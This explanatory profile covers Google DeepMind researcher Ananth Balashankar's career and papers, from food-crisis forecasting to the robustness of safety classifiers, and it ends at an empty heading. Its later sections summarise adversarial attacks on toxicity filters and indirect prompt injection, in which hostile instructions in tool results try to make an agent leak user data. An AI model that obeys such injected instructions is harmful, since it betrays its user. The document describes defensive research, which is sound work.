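# Ananth Balashankar: from an NYU doctorate to alignment research at Google DeepMind

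## His career in the public record, from IIT Kharagpur to Google DeepMind

Ananth Balashankar is a computer scientist who studies the safety and alignment of language models. The newest paper to give his affiliation, from January 2026, lists Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He studied in India, worked for three years as a software engineer at Google, earned a doctorate at New York University (NYU) in 2022 and then returned to Google as a researcher. His papers range from forecasting food crises to the mathematics of training chatbots. Much of his recent work is about making language models and content filters safer, and by his own account he has also helped train the ones that Google offers to the public.

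A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Post-training is the training that follows, meant to make the model helpful and safe. Before post-training, a model might well continue a question with more questions, but afterward it tends to answer, and to decline some requests.

Balashankar's papers use "alignment" in a narrow sense, to mean training a language model so that its answers score better on a measure of human preference or safety. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences to give each answer a number.

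Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on inputs that differ from its training data, including inputs designed to fool it. A filter that catches a plainly worded insult but misses the same insult with two letters swapped is not robust. One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add deceptive inputs like this to the training data.

### Kharagpur and the first years at Google, 2009–2017

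The dates of Balashankar's early career come from a CV he put online in about 2022, near the end of his doctorate. He studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur from 2009 to 2014 and left with bachelor's and master's degrees. In his last year he did research under Niloy Ganguly on location-based landmarks, which led to a 2014 paper on their use in shops. He spent the summer of 2012 at Microsoft Research India, working on a phone scheduler that took account of signal strength, and he shares a US patent on a related idea with his two supervisors there. In 2013 he worked on distributed systems for the University of Calgary and wrote open-source software for shopping-mall analytics through Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays students for such work. These projects had little to do with AI safety.

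Google hired him as a software engineer in London in October 2014. He worked on the Play Developer Console, the site where developers publish Android apps, and built its link to an age-rating system and a framework for public test versions of apps. In December 2015 he moved to Mountain View, California, to join the team that handled app recommendations in the Play Store, and he stayed until October 2017.

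A post on Google's research blog, *App Discovery with Google Play, Part 2* (Balashankar, Koc and Guimaraes, 2016), gives outside confirmation of that job and describes how the store filled its row of "You might also like" suggestions. The team trained a neural network to predict the next app a user would install from the apps they had installed before. Counting which apps people install together works poorly at this scale, because more than a million apps make about a trillion possible pairs. The network's final layer gives a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places related apps close together, so a search for an app's nearest neighbours yields candidates to suggest. A second network then reorders the candidates for each user, based on region, language and store searches. The install rate from these suggestions rose by 20% compared with a control group that got no reordering. The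 post gives no sample size or margin of error, so the figure is little more than a company's report of a product result.

The CV also lists a Play Store ranking model that he deployed "with the DeepMind team". He therefore first worked with the lab before his doctorate, when he was an engineer on a consumer product.

### The doctorate, 2017–2022

Balashankar began his PhD in 2017 at NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. His advisers were Lakshminarayanan Subramanian, a professor at NYU, and Alex Beutel, then a researcher at Google. In the summer of 2018 he interned at Google AI under Alyssa Lees and Chris Welty, studying whether models treat subgroups of people fairly. The next summer he interned at Google Health, where Beutel was one of his supervisors, and worked on the robustness of diagnostic models in pathology. From September 2019 until 2022 he was a student researcher in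 Google's Responsible ML team in New York, working on toxicity detection and on how language models resolve gendered pronouns. He then took a research job at Google, which he had first joined eight years earlier.

He also taught two courses at NYU, one on big data and machine learning systems in 2019 and one on networks and mobile systems in 2021, each with more than a hundred students. He mentored four master's students, two of whom, Aashish Dugar and Vikas Patidar, became his co-authors.

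The dissertation, *Enhancing Robustness through Domain Faithful Machine Learning*, is about building models that respect what experts already know about a subject. Its title page is dated May 2022 and lists both advisers. His page on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists the same work with a title that ends in "Deep Learning Systems" instead.

NYU gave Balashankar two prizes, both of which appear in *Ph.D. Achievements*, the computer science department's list of awards. He received the Harold Grad Memorial Prize in 2018–2019 and the Janet Fabri Prize in 2023, when Harish Karthikeyan also received it. His homepage describes the Grad prize as one for promising doctoral work and the Fabri prize as one for the best dissertation in computer science. He also claims two best-paper awards that are not on the department's list, one at a 2019 workshop on AI for social good and one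 at a 2024 workshop on trustworthy language processing.

### Back at Google, from 2022

The last position on Balashankar's CV is the student one, and a slightly later version adds papers but no new position. The main source for the years since is his homepage as of October 2025, where he describes his work as split between two parts of the company.

At Google Research he worked on the robustness and safety of classifiers and language models behind YouTube's advertising business, Bard (Google's first public chatbot) and Search Generative Experience, an experimental version of Google Search with AI-written answers. He says this work resulted in more than ten launches, reaching over a billion users.

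He is a Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, in the "GenAI Safety and Alignment team ...". He writes that he contributed to the post-training of Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 language models, as well as AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search by conversation.

All of these product claims come from Balashankar himself. He says only that he "contributed" to systems built by very large teams, without specifying which part of the training he worked on. Ahmad Beirami, a former research leader at Google DeepMind, provides some support, writing on his homepage that he led the launch of InfAlign for Gemini. InfAlign is a method for aligning a model with the way its answers will later be selected. Balashankar is the first author of the paper that introduced it, so by Beirami's account at least one idea from his published research reached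 the product.

The homepage gives no date for the move from Google Research to DeepMind. The product names narrow it down a little, since Google used the name Bard in 2023 and early 2024 and released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. Another clue comes from the slides for a Berkeley talk, *Leveraging News Data for AI-powered Food Insecurity Forecasts*, by Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger. They list his affiliation as Google DeepMind, with a note that he did the work while at NYU. The slides are dated October 28 with no year, but they cite sources from 2024, so the talk was in 2024 or later.

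Author lines on papers are better evidence of where someone works, because they come with a date. The newest is from January 2026, when Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, listed him at Google DeepMind and noted that he "contributed in an advisory role". The other authors were at Queen's University Belfast and University College London. Their subject is how to certify that a language model fails less often than some limit when most of the verdicts on its answers come from another language model, acting as judge. Since the judge makes mistakes, the method first measures them on a small set of answers that people have labelled. It estimates the share of bad answers that the judge flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of good answers that it flags wrongly (the false positive rate, FPR). If the limit on failures is α, the corresponding limit on flags is

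FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, a 25% limit on failures becomes a 30% limit on flagged answers. The test then lowers this limit to allow for chance and for error in the two estimated rates, so that it rarely certifies a model that fails too often.

The source for his job title and team is a page from October 2025, and the source for his employer is a paper from three months later. The dates matter because web pages can be out of date, and another page on Balashankar's website, with text from about 2021, still describes him as a PhD student.

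### Collaborators

As of 26 February 2026, dblp listed 30 distinct papers by Balashankar besides his dissertation, counting a preprint and its published version as one. They are grouped below by the year each first appeared, with his main co-authors.

| Years | Papers | With Subramanian | With Beutel | With Beirami | With Jacob Eisenstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
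| 2018–2022 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

During his doctorate, most of Balashankar's papers came out of Subramanian's group. Samuel Fraiberger of the World Bank regularly collaborated on the work with news, and Yan Shvartzshnaider and Thomas Wies on the privacy work. Beutel first appears as a co-author in 2021, on a paper about recommender systems that Subramanian also co-wrote and on another about the robustness of text classifiers. Google colleagues such as Xuezhi Wang, Ben Packer, Nithum Thain and Ed Chi also worked on the text classifier paper and were co-authors again in 2023.

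Balashankar's co-authorship shifted from Beutel to Beirami within a year. Both men co-wrote two papers with him from October 2023, one on improving robustness by generating human-like attacks and the other on helping safety classifiers generalise from a few examples. Beutel is not on any of the new papers after that, while Beirami is on three of the five from 2024, including InfAlign and a study of using one reward model across several languages. Eisenstein is also an author of those two.

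Beutel's move to OpenAI explains his disappearance. The Org's *Alex Beutel*, a profile on an organisation-chart website and not a strong source, dates the move to June 2023. If that is right, the papers of that October appeared after he left Google, but papers often come out months after the work is done. By June 2026 Beutel described himself as leading OpenAI's safety research, responsible for safety training, robustness, oversight and interpretability.

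Balashankar has continued to publish with Subramanian, with a new joint paper in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, on forecasting from time series and on air pollution and other sensor data. Another joint paper, "Domain Faithfulness Through Counterfactually Robust Learning", was under review for a 2026 conference, according to the homepage of its co-author Neelabh Madan. Its title echoes the theme of Balashankar's dissertation.

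The five newest papers have few co-authors in common, apart from Amir Aminifar, who co-wrote two, and Balashankar is not the first author of any of them. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, so his part in these papers was probably smaller. The note in *Noisy but Valid* confirms this for that paper.

These counts rely on author lists, which don't show who had the idea or ran the experiments. Coverage is also uneven. Balashankar mentions a 2023 article on food crises in *Science Advances*, but dblp has only the 2021 preprint.

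Beirami has also left Google. He announced on Bluesky his last day at DeepMind after three years there, and by early September 2025 he was writing about corporate work in the past tense. That November, his profile gave his current occupation as "stealth", the industry's word for a venture that its founders have not yet made public. Eisenstein has stayed at Google. An online biography in May 2025 described him as a research scientist there and a former faculty member at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Google's research site still had a page for him in August 2026. One of his main interests there is language variation, a long-standing subject of his, and how to make software handle it.

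## Doctoral research at NYU on causes, news and expert knowledge

A model that learns only from past data picks up accidental patterns along with real ones, and the data alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Balashankar built his dissertation around this problem. One of his examples is a system that predicted flu from Google searches. Its predictions drifted over time compared with those of a model that also used signals from the US Centers for Disease Control.

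Balashankar proposes using expert knowledge at every stage of building a model. Experts can help choose the model's inputs, called features, such as reports of drought for a famine forecast. They can set constraints, so that training penalises the model whenever it breaks a known rule. They can also describe situations missing from the data, which developers add as extra examples. Finally, they can decide what to test, such as whether a heart-disease model works equally well for different groups of patients. He calls models built this way "domain faithful".

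### Granger causality

Several chapters rely on Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond that series' own past. Suppose y is the severity of hunger in a district and x is the share of local news articles that mention drought. The test compares two regressions:

yₜ = a₀ + a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚyₜ₋ₚ + error

yₜ = a₀ + a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚyₜ₋ₚ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + b_q xₜ₋q + error

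The first regression predicts hunger from past hunger alone, and the second adds past news. If past news adds nothing to the prediction, its coefficients (b) are all zero. An F-test checks whether the second regression reduces the error by more than chance would explain. If it does, news (x) "Granger-causes" hunger (y).

The name is misleading, because a series can pass the test without causing anything. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent the storm, because low air pressure causes both. Similarly, an article about drought doesn't ruin a harvest. Journalists may also write about a famine because they already expect one, in which case the coming crisis explains the articles.

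### Forecasting food crises from the news

The largest application of the test is *Predicting food crises using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2023), published in *Science Advances*. The team tried to forecast food insecurity on the official five-phase scale, which runs from "minimal" to "famine". Experts at the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) assign a phase to each district in 37 countries three or four times a year. Figures on rainfall, prices and violence often arrive late or not at all there, and the team expected newspapers to report the same problems sooner.

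They collected 11.2 million English-language articles about the 37 countries, published between 1980 and 2020. They then looked for causes of hunger using a frame-semantic parser, a program that labels the role each phrase plays in a sentence. In a sentence about famine returning to a county where "floods and pests have ravaged crops", for example, it picks out "floods" and "pests". Starting from 13 phrases such as "famine" and "food crisis", they found 1,062 terms in the news. Running the parser on 93 books and papers about food insecurity added 149 more. One of the authors checked 50 articles by hand and found that the parser had identified about 90% of the causal passages correctly.

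The parser missed terms closely related to the ones it found, such as "terrorist" when it had found "terrorism". The team therefore added 738 words and phrases with similar meanings, for a total of 1,949. For every term and district, they calculated what share of the articles mentioning the district each month also mentioned the term.

The Granger test then cut the list from 1,949 terms to 167. If all 1,949 were useless, about 19 would pass the 1% threshold by chance, so most of the 167 probably have some predictive value, if the test's assumptions hold. The team selected the terms using only data from July 2009 to July 2010, before any of the periods it later used to evaluate the forecasts. Most of the selected terms fall into familiar groups such as conflict, weather, pests and economic trouble.

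The forecast comes from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts a district's phase three months ahead from earlier phases and six months of news about the district, its province and its country. For comparison, the team trained a "traditional" model on the same earlier phases plus conflict deaths, food prices, rainfall, vegetation and similar measures, which were available for 21 of the 37 countries. In every round of testing, the training data predated the test data.

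| Forecast | Error | Share of outbreak warnings that were right | Share of outbreaks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEWS NET experts | 0.1892 | 71% | 51% |
| Traditional model | 0.1486 | 80% | 62% |
| News model | 0.0989 | 80% | 77% |
| Traditional and news | 0.0819 | 80% | 91% |

The error is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical miss on the five-phase scale and gives large misses more weight. An outbreak is a rise to phase 3 ("crisis") or worse that lasts at least two periods. Of 1,852 outbreaks, the traditional model caught 1,145 and the combined model caught 1,677. The team set each model's alarm threshold so that 80% of its warnings were right. A live system would have to set its threshold in advance and might not reach 80%.

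Most of the news model's signal comes from articles that contain none of the 13 hunger phrases, so the model does more than pick up reports of a famine already under way. In an earlier version of the study, the team dropped every article that contained one of those phrases. The news model still cut the traditional model's error by 33.8%, compared with 34.1% with those articles included.

The dependence on newspapers is a more serious weakness. Forecasts were better where coverage was heavier, so censorship or lack of interest could hide a crisis. When Balashankar and colleagues removed the ten largest news sources, which supplied 38% of the articles, the combined model's error rose by 39% but remained lower than the traditional model's.

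The Somali district of Jamaame shows how the news can help. It went from phase 2 to phase 4 by July 2011, during the worst famine of this century. The share of local articles about conflict and violence began to rise five months earlier, while the official count included no conflict deaths there until the summer of 2012. When the team removed the conflict terms, the model failed to predict the crisis. However, the team chose this example after the fact.

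An aid agency can use the forecasts to decide where to send food, because they predict where hunger is likely to worsen. They don't show what would have prevented the famine, or how much hunger would fall if the fighting stopped or food prices dropped, because the model never compares a district with what would have happened there under a different policy. The authors state that extracting causes from text is different from statistical analysis of cause and effect. They also made their wording more careful, changing their description of the news indicators from "causally grounded" in the earlier version to "interpretable" in the published abstract.

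### Where the conflicting figures come from

Balashankar's own documents give different numbers for this study, mostly because they draw on the earlier preprint. That version, *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2021), used a linear regression instead of a random forest and limited the forecasts to the 15 of the 21 countries that had more than 20 food crises. A World Bank blog post about the published study gives another count, 37, which is the number of countries in the FEWS NET data. The team also tested the news model in the 16 countries outside the 21, where it beat the experts, but they had no traditional model to compare it with.

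The 32% figure also comes from the preprint. At 80% precision, meaning that 80% of warnings were right, the traditional model caught 962 of 1,797 crises, and adding the news caught another 581. Those 581 are 32% of all the crises, but they raise the number caught by 60%, so even the preprint's phrase "32% more food crises" is imprecise.

In *Research Statement*, an overview of his doctoral work written in about 2021, and in the introduction to his dissertation, Balashankar restates this as a 32% reduction in forecasting error. The preprint actually reports reductions of 34.1% with news alone and 40% with news and traditional measures together. The published version reports about a third and 45%.

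He also wrote in the statement that the World Bank's data science group would use the tool to allocate aid, and that the tool was the basis of a start-up called Velai. The preprint discloses that Subramanian co-founded Velai and that Balashankar held a small share of it. The published paper discusses only what aid organisations could do with the forecasts.

Other researchers have taken up the idea in *HungerGist* (2023), which cites the study and uses a deep learning model to pick out news phrases and events that signal a high or low risk of hunger. In a later column, *Reading between the lines*, Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues argue that news can give up to 12 months' warning.

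### A distance between words that depends on direction

The team in the food study had to discover likely causes, whereas Balashankar and Subramanian (2021), in *Learning Faithful Representations of Causal Graphs*, started from known causes and tried to build them into a language model. A causal graph is a set of arrows from causes to effects, such as one from "rain" to "delay". Language models represent words as embeddings, and the usual measures of distance between embeddings are symmetric, so "rain" is exactly as far from "delay" as "delay" is from "rain", and the direction of the arrow is lost.

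They replaced this with a distance that changes with direction. For two single words u and v, it starts from the sum of the differences between their numbers:

d(u, v) = (v₁ − u₁) + (v₂ − u₂) + … + (vₘ − uₘ)

If d is positive, the distance from u to v is d. Otherwise it is 10⁻ᵈ − 1, which grows very quickly as d falls. Suppose "rain" has the embedding (1, 2) and "delay" has (2, 3). From "rain" to "delay", d is 2, so the distance is 2. In the other direction, d is −2, so the distance is 99. The model can therefore represent rain as a cause of delay without representing delay as a cause of rain.

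A drawback of the formula is that it depends only on the total of each word's numbers, so it puts all single words in one order. Any two words with different totals get a direction, even if they are unrelated, and the model has to rely on the size of the distance to separate them.

The authors trained the existing language models BERT and RoBERTa on 815,233 pairs of causes and effects taken from news text and Wikipedia, plus an equal number of random pairs. Training rewarded the models for placing causes near their direct effects, spreading words evenly, and keeping words linked by long chains of causes further apart than words linked by short ones. They then used the resulting embeddings to rank answers to "What causes X?" questions from a set of 3,031 on Yahoo! Answers.

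The best version put a correct answer first 41.07% of the time, compared with 37.28% for an older method. That is the paper's headline relative improvement of 10.2%. The fairer comparison is with a RoBERTa model trained to recognise causal links without the new distance rules, which scored 38.74%. The gain over that model is 2.3 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. *Research Statement* claims a 21% improvement on Yahoo! Answers, but in the paper that figure is for a different task, predicting links in the causal graph.

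The method assumes its causal graph is correct, so if the source texts repeat a false belief about what causes a disease, the model will learn that belief too.

### Medical rules in a drug recommender

*Enhancing Neural Recommender Models through Domain-Specific Concordance* (Balashankar, Beutel and Subramanian, 2021) tested the dissertation's argument more directly by giving a model rules that were not fully evident in its data. The model used patients' diagnoses and history from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to predict which medicines doctors had prescribed.

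The rules were 349 pairs of diagnosis and medicine categories that medical experts had approved in an earlier study of Austrian patients. One pair links dermatophytosis, a fungal skin infection, to antifungal drugs. If the model recommends an antifungal for a patient with the infection on the hand, it should still recommend one when the infection is on the foot.

To teach the model this, the authors used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered examples so that a model learns which changes matter. They copied patient records and replaced one diagnosis with another from the same category. Nobody knows which drug a doctor would have prescribed for the altered patient, so the model only had to learn the right category of drug. It was penalised if any drug in that category scored lower for the altered patient than the prescribed drug did for the real one. This penalty had a weight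 of 0.2, and ordinary accuracy on the real records had a weight of 0.8.

Training G-BERT, then a leading model for the task, on the altered records raised its F1 score from 0.528 to 0.597. This score combines the share of recommended drugs that were right with the share of prescribed drugs that the model recommended. Giving G-BERT the relevant rule as an extra input instead raised the score only to 0.530.

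The second measure was how far a diagnosis had to change before the model dropped the expected type of drug. The authors counted steps in the standard tree of diagnoses, where two conditions in the same category are two steps apart. The average distance rose from 1.3 to 2.4 steps, which suggests that the model's predictions usually followed the rule within a category. Training aimed directly at this, so the rise is less surprising than the gain in accuracy.

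Balashankar and colleagues found the largest gains from rules linking diagnoses and drugs that rarely appeared together in the records. This is good evidence for the dissertation's main claim, because a model is least likely to learn these rules by itself. The same method improved accuracy much less on film recommendations, where the score rose from 0.7348 to 0.7351, and on music, where it rose from 0.389 to 0.394. The rules for those tasks covered only people's tendency to stay with the same kind of film or song.

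The medical records show what doctors prescribed, so a higher score means closer agreement with those doctors. It doesn't mean that patients would recover faster. The doctors departed from the rules in 2,530 of the 14,807 cases where a rule applied, perhaps often for good reason. The authors write that doctors would still need to review such a system's recommendations closely.

### His views on experts and models

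In the drug study, computer scientists turned the medical rules into code. Balashankar argues in *Research Statement* that experts should be able to do more of this themselves. He wanted a shared language in which a doctor could state a rule in familiar terms and software would turn it into training penalties or extra examples. His dissertation describes a prototype that also reports how often a model breaks each rule, so the doctor can adjust it. With this system's automatic tuning, the drug recommender's F1 score rose further, to 0.613.

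He also thinks researchers should judge a method by how it works in use. He calls this "end-to-end system design" and says algorithms should be "evaluated and deployed in the real world". Most of his doctoral papers don't meet this standard, since the food, question-answering and drug studies all measured success on existing data.

His third concern is ethical. Turning expertise into a constraint involves deciding which data a model should represent and what the model is for, and he wants experts from other fields to help make those decisions. For a model that diagnoses heart disease, for example, someone has to decide how to balance its errors across groups of patients, and he writes that this choice "cannot be made blindly". Examining the balance may also reveal old biases in how medical instruments measure different people. He doesn't say who should decide when experts disagree.

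The statement also describes plans to forecast neighbourhood air quality with pollution scientists. *FieldFormer* (Balashankar and Subramanian, 2025), a later paper on sensor data, presents a model for networks with few and noisy sensors. To estimate a reading at a given place and time, the model gathers nearby readings, using a learned speed to convert time gaps into distances. It then combines them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The authors report that the model consistently beats earlier methods at predicting sensor readings. They aim only to estimate conditions around the sensors, because data from so few sensors can't determine conditions far away.

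## Experiments on making safety classifiers and agents robust

At Google, Balashankar used counterfactual data augmentation, the technique behind his drug recommender, to make text classifiers more robust. Safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or acceptable, often learn shortcuts. If most training comments that mention a certain group are insults, a classifier may treat the group's name as a sign of an insult.

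Training on altered sentences can correct this. For example, a moderator might label "Left-handed people are silly" as rude. Changing "left-handed" to "right-handed" leaves the sentence just as rude, so the label should stay the same. But "Left-handed people are tired of being called silly" reports rudeness without being rude, so the label should change. A classifier trained on all three sentences is less likely to rely on the word "left-handed".

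### Insults and descriptions of insults

Earlier researchers had mostly changed only the group mentioned in a comment. *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also varied the comment's intent, distinguishing "directed" comments, aimed at a person or group, from more factual "descriptive" ones. The two attributes are correlated in real data because some groups receive more directed comments than others. The Perspective API, a toxicity classifier for online forums, labelled "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists" as toxic, although human annotators did not.

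The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT on 130,721 template sentences that combined different groups with both kinds of intent. Training pushed the model's scores for two sentences closer together when only the group differed, and further apart when a change of intent changed the label. They also reweighted the sentences to offset differences in how often each intent appeared with each group.

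They then tested the model on real forum comments from a collection of about 1.8 million. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

Overall AUC rose by only 0.52%. The largest gain, 6.98%, was for comments that mention Black people, and is the source of the "up to 7%" in the abstract. On his homepage, Balashankar cites a 6% improvement in detecting toxicity, without limiting it to one group.

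The 7% in the results section is a gain over ordinary BERT, although the abstract presents it as a gain over existing robustness methods. Against the best earlier method, the gain for the same group was 3.1% on directed comments and 4.1% on descriptive ones. The new model did worse than that method on directed comments about women, LGBT people and disabled people.

The authors also adapted the method to pronouns. In a sentence about a nurse and a patient, changing "her shift" to "his shift" shouldn't change who is working the shift. The correlation between a pronoun's gender and the profession the model linked it to fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the F1 score rose from 0.93 to 0.95.

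### Labelling altered sentences with less human work

Templates cover only a few kinds of sentence, and paying people to label thousands of altered sentences is expensive. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a model to do most of the labelling. Their two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and deciding whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, were not about safety.

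A program called Polyjuice rewrote the sentences in eight ways, such as adding a negation or inserting a phrase. The authors looked for rewrites that would teach the model the most, using a score that compares predictions from several randomly altered versions of a classifier:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between two labels. Suppose one version gives a review a 95% chance of being positive and another gives it 5%. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.29, so the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. If both versions had given 50%, the score would be 0. The method therefore favours sentences for which the versions make confident but conflicting predictions.

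People labelled 100 altered sentences. A second classifier learned from these how altering a sentence changes its label, and then labelled 900 more. The main classifier trained on all 1,000.

The film-review classifier got 17% to 21% of the altered test sentences wrong when it was trained without any altered sentences, depending on the type of rewrite. With the full method it got 1.4% to 2.2% wrong, about the same as when people labelled all 1,000. The 100 human labels alone brought the error down to between 2.6% and 7.2%, so the machine's labels account for the smaller part of the gain.

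The classifier's error also fell on reviews from other sources, from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon and from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp. The preprint's abstract reports a 14–21% reduction in errors across six outside datasets, but the figures in its table give a reduction of 22–36%.

Robustness carried over less well to unfamiliar rewrites. When the researchers left one type out of training, the error on that type was between 5% and 13%, lower than without augmentation but several times higher than when they trained on that type directly. They conclude that training needs many kinds of altered sentence, and warn that the second classifier's labels may diverge from the correct ones.

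An outside study, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), found a similar benefit from variety in models for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. Models trained on altered examples did worse on data like their training data but better on data from elsewhere, and diverse alterations improved performance.

### Imitating human attackers

People try to fool classifiers, which Polyjuice doesn't do. Collecting human attacks is slow and costly, so in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate them. They wanted to know whether the imitations would protect a classifier against later attacks by people.

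Their main task, called ANLI, is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, people had written statements to fool a series of models. The researchers trained on 16,946 attacks from the first round and tested on all three.

They tried two ways of generating imitations. In direct imitation, a language model learned to write an attack from the unchanged part of an example and its correct label. In steered imitation, a small classifier also nudged the text towards that label as the model wrote. They chose a generator no more capable than the classifier it was helping to train, so any gain had to come from the training data.

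| Training data | Round 1 accuracy | Round 2 accuracy | Round 3 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Same, plus word swaps | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Same, plus direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Same, plus steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The imitations helped the classifier against later human attacks, while swapping words for synonyms mostly made it worse. Even so, the improved classifier got more than half of the later attacks wrong. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

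Neither an attack's success rate nor the accuracy of its labels was a good predictor of its value in training. The word swaps fooled the classifier 98% of the time, more often than either kind of imitation. When the researchers checked 100 examples from each method, 51% of the word swaps had the right label, compared with only 39% of the direct imitations. They call these findings surprising and do not fully explain them.

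The evidence is weaker for hate speech, the task closest to a real safety filter. Direct imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round of attacks it had learned from but didn't help on the two later rounds. Steered imitation raised AUC on those rounds from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but the standard errors were about as large as the gains.

The later human attacks also came from an existing dataset, so nobody was trying to fool the improved classifiers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might adapt to them. When there were fewer than 500 human attacks to imitate, the gains didn't carry over to later rounds.

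Training on attacks also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary examples. Its accuracy on MNLI, a standard test of the same skill, fell from 86% to 77% after training on human attacks, and to 66% after steered imitations were added. A content filter with a similar loss would make many more mistakes on everyday messages.

### Learning a new rule from five examples

When a new slur or form of abuse appears, moderators may have only a handful of examples. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to build a classifier from just five examples. They used a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments and another of moral judgements about everyday behaviour, each divided into five rules. They held out one rule at a time and trained PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter Google language model,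 on the other four.

The method supplements the five new examples with the 100 most similar examples from the old rules. It then uses prompt tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and learns a small set of numbers to place before each input. There were about 50,000 of these numbers, few enough to learn from 105 examples.

On the Wikipedia comments, the best versions of the method reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the rule, which was 0.09 to 0.13 above the best method that used only the five examples. The choice of extra examples mattered a lot. For moral judgements about authority, similar examples raised the F1 score from 19.2% to 36.3%, but random ones raised it only to 20.1%. Scores on all five moral rules stayed below 40%, so the classifier would still have made many mistakes.

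The held-out rules weren't entirely new, because the categories overlap. The labels "toxic" and "obscene", for instance, have a correlation of 0.68. Balashankar and colleagues also found gains for rules with little overlap, but caution that the results may not extend to other kinds of task. All the data were in English, and most of the annotators were white Americans.

### Searching for unknown kinds of failure

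A team can use this method only after finding a few examples of the new abuse. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024), with Balashankar as the last author, tested whether software could find new kinds of abuse by itself. The researchers hid one of five categories of toxic comment and gave each method 25 comments from the other four. They then counted how often each method's output both fooled the Perspective API and belonged to the hidden category.

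The best method fooled the classifier with a new category of attack only about 5% of the time. The methods that fooled the classifier most often mainly produced variations on previously seen categories. This limits adversarial training, because a classifier can't be trained on attacks that its generator never produces.

Small differences between the methods mean little, because the samples were small and the language model that categorized the comments was only 76% to 86% accurate. Balashankar and his co-authors also note that what counts as a new kind of abuse is subjective. They generated most of the attacks with PaLM 2, a 2023 model far weaker than 2026 models, so the 5% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. They gave the attacks to the Perspective team to use in further training.

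Balashankar doesn't say on his homepage which paper won his award at TrustNLP, the 2024 workshop on trustworthy language processing. His dblp page has two entries from June 2024, the month of the workshop, that fit its subject. They are this paper and "Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions", and either could have won the award.

### Training an agent against an adversary

Unlike classifiers, which only label text, language-model agents act on it, using tools such as web search to complete tasks. The text a tool returns may contain hostile instructions, and an agent that follows them might leak its user's data. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

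In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues wanted a better defence than training agents on known attacks. Balashankar is the fifth of the seven authors. They point out on the paper's project page that people design the known attacks by hand, which limits their variety and leaves agents open to new ones.

In adversarial reinforcement learning, the agent instead practises against an opponent that is also learning. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as finding a fact online. The agent calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, but the result may contain an instruction that the user never gave. The agent succeeds if it finishes the task and ignores any such instruction, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Finishing the task has to count towards the reward because an agent that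 refused to do anything would be safe but useless.

Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, the opponent changes its attacks as the agent improves, so the agent keeps facing unfamiliar ones. But the opponent is itself a model, and an agent that learns to resist it may remain vulnerable to a person who attacks in a different way.

Other researchers have developed similar methods for chatbots. A few months earlier, Liu (2025) and six colleagues had introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *MAGIC*, a 2026 paper, trains one model to disguise harmful requests and another to refuse them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also from 2026, drops the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and reports a defender that is both more helpful and harder to attack.

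Two papers from autumn 2026 on defending agents against adaptive injections, *CoER* (2026) and *AdvSim2Real* (2026), cite the work by Wang and colleagues. A third team, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), considers this line of research too narrow and writes in *AgentSafeEvo* that most of it deals with chatbot safety or injections in web tasks. They trained an attacker and a defender together on a wider range of tasks and attacks, and report that the agent became more robust without losing its general abilities.

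## Reward models and inference-aware alignment

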